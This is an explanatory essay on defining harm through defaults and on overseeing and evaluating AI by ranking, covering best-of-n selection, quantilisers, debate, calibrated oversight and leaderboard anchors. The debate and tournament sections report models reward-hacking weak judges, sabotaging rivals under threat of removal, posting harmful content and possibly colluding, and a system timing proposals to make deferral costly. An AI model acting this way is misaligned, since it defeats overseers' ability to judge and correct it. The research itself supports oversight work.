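Their definition also leads to a different conclusion about the two treatments. If $d$ is the utility of survival and the doctor can choose either treatment or none, each treatment harms 16 patients in 100, because another option would have saved them. This standard would be reasonable if the doctor could tell in advance which treatment each patient needed, but when the doctor can't, it hides the main difference between the treatments, which is that only one kills people who would otherwise have lived.

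### Failing to give a benefit

Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed Robin. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) counts cases like this among the most serious challenges to the account, because Batman seems only to have failed to do Robin a favour.

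Both causal definitions can avoid this verdict. Under one, Batman does no harm if the default action is to keep the clubs. Under the other, Robin isn't harmed if the default utility is that of having no clubs, because he hasn't fallen below it. The verdict changes if Robin was entitled to the clubs. Richens and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for, and Beckers and colleagues imagine that Robin is a caddy who has received new clubs at the start of every season. Beckers and colleagues also suggest that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

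The formulas therefore don't determine whether an outcome counts as a harm or a missed benefit. Someone has to decide what the person could reasonably expect and set the default accordingly. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength because it makes clear exactly where people disagree, but they offer no general method for choosing the default.

A default action has an advantage over a default utility when several people are involved. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a golf club, and Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding one. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice's decision also led to the robbery, so by Beckers and colleagues' definition she harmed Bob too. With default actions, a designer can give Alice and Eve separate defaults.

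### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

Beckers and colleagues avoid this with a more refined test of causation, which can hold some actual facts fixed. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

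Richens and colleagues get the same result by counting only some of the paths through which an act affects a person. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they ignore the effect of Alice's act on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob directly. They don't always ignore such effects, though. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots a prisoner whom Eve is about to torture to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief did harm and may doubt that the shooter did. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm, which includes the effect on Eve, for the shooting.

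Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller pick the paths that give the desired answer. The criticism is fair, but holding facts fixed can also go wrong. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, and the officer's choice counts as harm. A designer who reports both direct and total harm at least shows where the two differ.

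### The list of alternatives

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the designer includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, but less badly than the collision would have. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if his car had alerted him.

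Suppose Bob's utility is 0 for the collision, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 1 for no injury. If the default is to do nothing, hitting the fence causes no harm and a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert Bob, and he is right about his driving, the harm is 0.5. Beckers and colleagues' definition also depends on which actions were available. They call an act strictly harmful only if the alternative would have turned out no worse. Hitting the fence therefore harmed Bob, but not strictly, if the car could otherwise only have done nothing, whereas the harm was strict if it could also have alerted him. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, likewise argues that only some alternatives are relevant to a judgement of harm.

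Comparing more than two options in pairs can produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example of treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active.

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover with side effects |
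| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side effects |

Sawant and Stensrud rank the outcomes from worst to best: death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent infection, recovery with side effects, and recovery without them. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. If a hospital takes its current treatment as the default and switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose, it can make two apparently sensible changes, from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, and leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than with no treatment.

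The circle arises because counting winners and losers ignores how much each person gains or loses, the same weakness Whitfill and Slocum found in ordinal comparisons. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utility instead. Richens and colleagues' definition also avoids the circle, because it measures the size of each harm and benefit. If the hospital switches only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, every switch raises expected utility, so the hospital can't return to where it began.

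### What a system's behaviour reveals about harm

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so a trial gives the survival rate for each option but not the number of people killed by the treatment who would otherwise have lived. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that a similar limit applies to inferring how much harm an AI system believes it is doing.

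They assume that the system acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the results of each decision, and that observers can see those results. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a good outcome under the default and $p$ the chance under the system's decision. By their definition, the harm that the system expects must then lie between

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p_0,\; 1 - p).$$

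(Their theorem as printed has $p$ in place of $1-p$, which seems to be a slip. It would put the harm of either treatment at 0.3 or more, although only 20% of patients die.)

For both treatments, $p_0$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.8, so the range is 0 to 0.2. If a system recommends treatment 2, its behaviour is consistent with believing that the treatment kills nobody who would have lived, or that it kills 20 such patients in every 100. The range narrows as outcomes become more certain, and shrinks to zero if the treatment always works.

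We can learn even less about fairness from behaviour, if a fair decision is one that would have had the same expected result for a person from a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with the system believing its decisions are fair in this sense. An auditor who wants a single figure for harm therefore needs both a record of what the system did and evidence about how the treatment works, such as a test for the allergy.

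### What the designer has to write down

The designer should describe the default in enough detail for someone else to calculate the harm. Richens and colleagues' definition requires an action or a policy, and Beckers and colleagues' requires a level of welfare and a list of the alternatives. In the case of the man who asked about ibuprofen, "no chatbot" would be too vague because it doesn't specify whether he would have asked a pharmacist.

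The designer should also record who sets the default. The self-driving car's manufacturer gets a better verdict by listing only two options, and Bob gets a better one by adding a third. A company therefore shouldn't make the final choice of default when its own system is being judged. For medical advice, a clinical body that doesn't sell the system could choose the default after asking patients what they expect.

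Finally, the designer has to check whether the system can change the default. Suppose the default is usual practice, and an AI system that allocates care withholds treatment 1 so often that giving nothing becomes usual. The expected harm of withholding it then falls from 0.3 to 0, although no patient is better off. A default utility based on what people expect can also fall as they get used to worse care. The designer can prevent this by basing the default on practice from before the system was introduced and letting only people outside the project revise it, for example when a better treatment becomes available.

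## Overseeing an AI by ranking its options

Defaults for judging harm matter most when someone must decide what an AI system may do next. Often the system proposes $n$ answers or actions and a person or a weaker model picks the best, which is called best-of-n selection. The overseer needs little to do this, since they can compare two plans without a written standard for either.

Developers also automate it. A reward model scores $n$ answers to a prompt $x$, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

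$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; r(x, y).$$

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that choosing the highest-scoring proposal can select an answer that the score overrates instead of a good one, and that using several reward models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even with a perfect scorer, the best proposal may not be good enough.

### When every proposal is bad

Suppose each of eight independent proposals has a 10% chance of being acceptable. The chance that none of them is acceptable is

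$$0.9^8 = 0.43.$$

An overseer who can only rank proposals still approves one when none is acceptable, so even with a flawless ranking, the approved proposal is unacceptable 43% of the time. Adding proposals lowers this figure slowly, and it takes 22 proposals to bring it below 10% and 44 to bring it below 1%.

Even that assumes the proposals fail independently, and proposals from one model tend to share its mistakes. If the model always succeeds on 10% of tasks and always fails on the rest, each proposal still has a 10% chance of being acceptable, but on 90% of tasks all of them fail, however many the overseer requests.

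Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't solve this, because a tie doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. This applies to the "no preference" verdict that *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) adds, as it does to the clinicians' ties on safety.

With a minimum standard, the overseer checks each proposal against the standard, ranks only those that pass, and approves nothing if none do. If the check is perfect, the overseer rejects the whole set 43% of the time and approves an acceptable proposal the other 57%.

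Real checks are imperfect, and an error is more likely across eight proposals than on one. If a check wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable proposals, it will pass at least one in 34% of the sets where all eight are unacceptable. At an error rate of 1%, that falls to 8%. A designer should therefore choose the standard by how often it lets at least one unacceptable proposal through in a whole set, and tighten it when the number of proposals goes up.

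The overseer can also keep ranking but always include "defer" among the options, meaning that the system hands the decision to a person or leaves things as they are. A proposal then has to rank above deferring as well as above the other proposals. This works as a minimum standard only if deferring is safe, which it isn't for a car already moving along a winding road. The system may also be able to make deferring more harmful, for example by presenting its plan one minute before a deadline, when every alternative looks worse.

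### Whether judges use the option to reject

*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list instead of writing text, on 100 sums of the form $a + b - c$, each with three possible answers and "None". When the right answer was on the list, Jev picked it 99% of the time. When it was missing, Jev picked "None" only 7% of the time. For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, Jev chose 639 over 642, 644 and "None".

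Jev could recognise these errors. When the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each answer, it rejected all three in 99% of the same cases. They also tried counting the list as rejected whenever the probability Jev gave "None" passed a threshold, even if another option was more likely. With a threshold chosen on other problems, correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, and accuracy when the right answer was present stayed at 97%.

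The failure isn't universal. Jev made no errors on questions about refund policy, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons before answering, made none on the same arithmetic lists. But difficulty also affects other models of Jev's kind. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), such models chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of lists filled with random wrong choices, but in only 7% to 37% of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. Without that option, their average confidence in a wrong choice on the legal lists was at least 0.74, so a confident pick doesn't show that the list contains a right answer.

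An overseer can avoid much of this by first asking whether each proposal is acceptable, and then which of the acceptable ones is best. The second question still requires comparisons, because ratings often can't distinguish the best proposals. When Landesberg had a judge rate four answers to each prompt, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time. Before relying on this method, a developer should also test it on sets in which every proposal is known to be bad.

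### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantiliser limits what can go wrong when the ranking is mistaken. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarised the idea in *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

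Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the steps behind its guarantee. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantiliser. Discarding everything outside the top fraction $q$ leaves a total probability of $q$, so the system divides the remaining probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

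$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be a cost that the ranking overlooks, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. If a human administrator would wipe a database once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 1,000, wherever the ranking places that action. If the ranking puts it first, a system that always takes the top-ranked action wipes the database every time.

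Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar limit if the proposals come from the trusted distribution. An action $a$ can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ proposals, which has probability at most $n\,D(a)$. The expected harm from picking the best of eight is therefore at most eight times that of a single draw from the distribution. This bound does not hold when an untrusted system writes the proposals.

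The guarantee is useful only if the trusted distribution has a low expected cost. In the earlier example, 90% of proposals were unacceptable. If each of those costs 1, the distribution has an expected cost of 0.9, and with $q = 0.1$ the bound is 9, which is useless because the cost cannot exceed 1. The top tenth of the proposals may all be unacceptable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a good distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe, but leaves open where such distributions come from.

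Repetition weakens the bound as well. If a system chooses from the top tenth at each of three steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 ($10^3$) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers built from human demonstrations did better than the maximising agent on all three tasks. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than imitating the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.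 The result is still consistent with the theory, which limits the damage but doesn't imply that quantilisers will beat imitation.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect this kind of limit to be worthwhile, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where the ranking is right. That seems a fair objection to quantilising every decision. It is weaker if only a few dangerous decisions are quantilised, such as changes to a live database, where ordinary human choices are a reasonable source of trusted actions.

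### Debate between two answers

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still understand one debater's explanation of the other's mistakes.

The judge of a debate usually gives a relative verdict, and has to name a winner even if both debaters are wrong. If one debater argues that the man with high blood pressure can take ibuprofen for as long as he likes, and the other argues that a single tablet would kill him, each may expose the other's error, but the judge can't reject both answers.

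Most experiments leave this case out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) always set one true statement against one false one, on scientific topics that few people know. They chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate clearly raised the judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would give 50%. Weighted voting by groups of judges reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

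If the true statement had been missing from 30% of the debates, a judge with 57.6% accuracy on the rest would have endorsed a true statement only 40% of the time. The design also favours debate over the usual alternative, consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, whereas every debate included a debater arguing for it, which nobody can guarantee outside an experiment.

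Asking the judge whether an answer is correct, rather than how it ranks, avoids the problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with it. The judge then ruled the solution correct or incorrect, so it could reject a wrong answer without having a better one. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, compared with hearing only the proposer. In those three, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often.

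In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate made no difference. The judges there also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks its criticism. Later rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so a single critique may be enough when the aim is only to check an answer.

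Debate can also supply the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the solver learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

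These gains depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that the players will probably fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

### What contestants do when only rank pays

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying them for what each produces, provided they are neutral about risk. The employer sets the pay gap between ranks so that extra effort raises a worker's expected pay by as much as it raises the value of the output. This result is encouraging for oversight by ranking because the employer never has to measure anyone's output exactly.

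Later work on tournaments identified two problems, sabotage and collusion. Both arise because A's chance of beating B depends only on the difference in their output, $x_A - x_B$. A gains as much by lowering B's output by one unit as by raising its own, and will prefer sabotage if it takes less effort. If both agree to produce five units less, their odds stay the same and both save effort. Under a fixed standard, A would gain nothing from B's failure, and two contestants who both reduced their effort could both fail.

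Some AI experiments show behaviour close to sabotage. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues told four leading models that only one could win and that losers would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, a score for boasting, attacks, flattery and inflammatory language rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. When the models voted on which proposal was worst, they increasingly marked rivals down to save themselves. But peer voting reduced the competitive behaviour overall, and the results broadly matched the models' standing on a public leaderboard.

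The experiment combined the threat of removal with the rule that only one could win, so it doesn't show how much rank alone contributed. Adding a judge that scored proposals against fixed criteria lowered the competitive score on the essays to 0.71. But on a difficult search task, the same kind of judge cut accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10, perhaps because it discouraged the guesses such searches need.

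Other results fit tournament theory less well. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, the points that posts earn on an online forum, and could see one another's standing. The top three places went to the agents that chose harmful content least often. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices, whereas the theory assumes that contestants do what benefits them. Agents also chose harmful content more often after a moderator had removed a post (63.3%) than after a clean round (34.5%). Some of that difference may arise because the agents most inclined to post harmful content had the most posts removed.

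None of these results is evidence of collusion. In *CSP* (2025), a simulator in which AI agents rewrite documents to rank higher in a search, some groups of agents produced increasingly similar documents, and quality fell slightly over the rounds. The agents could have produced this pattern by copying whoever ranked first, without any agreement. People sometimes collude to avoid effort, but that motive is weaker in AI training, where a model usually isn't penalized for effort. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the two rewards always added up to the same total, so the players couldn't both gain from a deal. An overseer choosing among proposals from copies of one model is less protected against collusion. If the copies all prefer the same unacceptable plan, they can all propose it, and an overseer who only ranks the proposals will approve it.

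### Calibrated Collective Oversight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* combines relative judgements with a fixed target. In its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the main agent gives each available action $a$ a utility $U(a)$, and several weaker overseers give it scores $q_i(a)$. The designer also names a cautious baseline action $a_0$. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

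$$U(a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|.$$

As in attainable utility preservation, the penalty is relative, but it compares overseers' scores instead of what the agent could achieve.

The target is absolute. The designer chooses an acceptable violation rate $\alpha$ in advance, and after each step the system updates the penalty's weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

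where $\ell_t$ is the loss from any violation at that step and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation with a loss of 1 adds 0.09 to the weight and a clean step subtracts 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel the extra caution from one violation.

Starting from a weight of zero, the average loss after $T$ steps is guaranteed to be at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\bar{\lambda}/\eta + 1}{T},$$

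where $\bar{\lambda}$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. If $\bar{\lambda} = 1$, the limit in this example is 21% after 100 steps and 11.1% after 1,000. The proof assumes that the baseline never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it. If they score a harmful action exactly like the baseline, no weight will stop the agent from taking it.

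Like attainable utility, the penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also applies to actions that the overseers like better than the baseline. Suppose five overseers each give the baseline 6 out of 10, and the agent gives it a utility of 4. Two other actions each have a utility of 9, but the overseers all give one of them 8 and the other 4. Each score is 2 away from the baseline's, so both actions have a penalty of 10. With a penalty weight of 0.6, both end up with a value of 3, so the system chooses the baseline over an action that the agent and every overseer preferred. Penalizing only drops in the overseers' scores would avoid this, but it would also let through any action that they had been fooled into scoring highly.

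*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tests the method on two text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or betraying others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main agent, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for harm, dishonesty, unfairness, broken trust and disregard for other people's choices. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game.

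| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to the targets, much closer than the guarantee requires after only 100 steps. With a target of 15%, the agent lost no reward in the first game but about a fifth of its reward in the second.

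The violation rate, however, is also relative to the available actions. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. If every action involved a betrayal, choosing one with a single betrayal added nothing to the loss. Always taking the baseline action therefore scores exactly 0.0%, however many people the player deceived.

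This measure is fair to an agent that has no better choice, but it hides cases where all eight proposals are unacceptable. A designer using the method outside a game should also record the total number of violations and have the system stop and ask a person whenever even the least bad option exceeds a fixed limit.

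## Grading models against each other or against a fixed standard

Unlike an overseer, who judges one decision at a time, an evaluator judges a whole model, usually from its answers to several hundred prompts. The evaluator has three main ways to turn those answers into a grade.

One way to rank models with few comparisons is to choose an anchor model and have a judge compare every other model with it. A model whose answers beat the anchor's on 450 of 750 prompts has a win rate of 60%, and the evaluator ranks the models by win rate. In a tournament, the judge compares every model with every other, and the evaluator turns the results into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. Another way is to check each model's answers against a fixed standard, such as a rubric or a program that tests code, and report how many answers pass.

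Comparing 22 models on 750 prompts takes 15,750 comparisons with an anchor and 173,250 in a tournament. Grading them against a fixed standard takes 16,500 separate checks. Adding another model takes 750 more comparisons with an anchor but 16,500 more in a tournament. This difference helps explain why public benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use anchors.

### Choosing the anchor

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* measures how much the choice of that one model affects the ranking. Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five LLM judges compare every pair of 22 models on every prompt in Arena-Hard-v2.0, which contains 500 difficult user questions and 250 creative-writing requests. This produced 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the one based on all pairs.

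They measured the match with Kendall's correlation. If an anchor puts $D$ of the 231 pairs of models in the opposite order to the tournament, the correlation is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{231}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. The table shows six of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The human ranking comes from votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Anchor | Pairs in the opposite order | Correlation with tournament | Correlation with human ranking |
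|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 6 | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 21 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

The strongest of the 22 models, o3, was the worst anchor by both measures. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was the second worst at reproducing the tournament. The best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, ranked in the middle.

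Very strong or very weak models make poor anchors because their results are too predictable. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so win rates against o3 on those prompts couldn't help rank the other models, even if they differed greatly in quality.

The judges also recorded whether each loss was slight or clear, which recovers some of the information. With that distinction, two models received different verdicts on an average of 45% of prompts when the anchor was o3, and on 61% when it was o3 Mini, the most informative of the 22 anchors.

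A prompt helps to decide which of two models is better only if the models get different verdicts on it. Suppose one model gets the better verdict on 55% of these useful prompts, an edge of 5 points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a standard statistical test needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting that edge. Dividing 617 by the share of prompts that are useful gives the total needed, which is 1,372 with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750. If the evaluator ignored the difference between slight and clear losses, at most a third of the prompts would be useful with o3, and the total would rise to at least 1,851. Detecting an edge of 10 points takes only 341 prompts in total, even with o3.

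It is easy to overestimate what 750 prompts can show, because they are enough to measure one win rate fairly well. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, uses a general bound on the number of independent comparisons $K$ that keeps the error in such a rate below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$K \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

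For an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, $K$ is about 738. Separating two models that are 5 points apart is harder, because both win rates have errors and the two models get the same verdict on many prompts. The bound also covers only sampling error, not the error from testing on prompts unlike the ones users will send.

The case for a middling anchor is weaker when the aim is to match human opinion. As an anchor, Qwen3 235B was the third worst at reproducing the tournament but the second best at matching the human ranking, and no anchor's correlation with that ranking was above 0.58. The tournament reflects the judge's tastes, so an anchor could reproduce it perfectly and still rank models in an order people would reject. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

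They advise against using an anchor for three models or fewer, or when a natural baseline exists. For example, a company can compare its new chatbot directly with its current one. For a long leaderboard, they recommend choosing a middling model as the anchor and publishing how often it separates the other models. That figure will change as better models arrive and the anchor becomes relatively weak. The evaluator then has to replace the anchor, and win rates against the old and new anchors are not comparable.

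### When a judge's preferences form a cycle

Ranking by win rate assumes that a judge who prefers A to the anchor, and the anchor to B, would also prefer A to B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval's instructions by looking for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on the same instruction. No ranking of the three answers fits such verdicts. The table shows how often cycles occurred in four groups of three models.

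| Models, strongest first | Gaps in quality | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, though least so when all three models were close in quality. A preference for answers in a certain position explained some but not all of the cycles. Both judges are old, and current ones are probably more consistent, but nearly equal answers are likely to cause some cycles with any judge.

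Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models in both orders. When they averaged the results over all the instructions, no three models formed a cycle any more. But the ranking still changed with the anchor, for example between Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus.

Changing the anchor can change a ranking even when the results contain no cycle, because the ranking depends on how large each model's margin over the anchor is. Suppose A beats the anchor in 62% of comparisons and B beats it in 58%, but B beats A in 52%. These results fit a single order, with B first, A second and the anchor last, but ranking by win rate against the anchor puts A first. Another anchor, with different strengths, could put B first.

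Xu and colleagues measure this kind of inconsistency much as Xing did with loops of models, by using two results to predict a third. If A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that A will beat B with probability

$$\sigma(1.39 - 0.41) = 0.73.$$

The further the actual rate is from 73%, the greater the inconsistency. By this measure, too, GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models were close.

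A tournament reduces the problem because no single opponent decides the ranking. Replacing AlpacaEval's anchor with a tournament took ten times as many comparisons and modestly raised the correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, from 95.0% to 96.4% by Spearman's measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% by Kendall's. For 20 models, the rise in Kendall's correlation means that the tournament ordered about 13 of the 190 pairs differently from the human ranking, compared with about 17 for the anchor.

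Xu and colleagues also tried a method that avoids most of the extra matches. It works like a binary search, pairing a new model with opponents closer and closer to its own level. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes 5 matches instead of 19, and the ranking is almost as good.

### Gaming a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, the source of the human ranking in both studies, is itself a tournament, and developers advertise their places in it. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417, enough for second place. But the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version the public could download was later ranked 32nd. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its own policies.

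Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) described a wider problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A few large companies could test several private versions of a model on the site before choosing one to release, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

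Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will overstate that version's true strength by about 20 points on average, an advantage that a rival testing only one version doesn't get.

Access to the site's data can also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more of it, the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real for people who ask such questions, but it overstates the improvement for everyone else.

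LMArena disputed several of the figures and argued that a company that submits more versions for testing isn't treating its rivals unfairly. It pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and it refused to publish scores for the others because nobody outside could test them. It did agree to change how it selects models for comparison. The site had already begun offering a ranking adjusted for length and formatting in 2024, and has since made it the default.

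The reply is a reasonable answer to the problem of luck, because a released model keeps collecting votes and a lucky score should fall. But new votes can't correct for voters' taste. If a company picks the one version in 27 whose cheerful tone voters like best, later voters will probably like it too. The adjustment for length and formatting removes part of that advantage, but it doesn't cover tone, and Tripathi and colleagues moved weak models far up a ranking just by making them more assertive. Publishing the number of private versions behind each score would at least let readers judge how much selection there was.

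### A standard taken from real work

Even an accurate ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a particular job. The research group Epoch AI tests this by giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The score is the percentage of rubric items that the work meets, and only 100% means that Epoch would hand the task over to the model.

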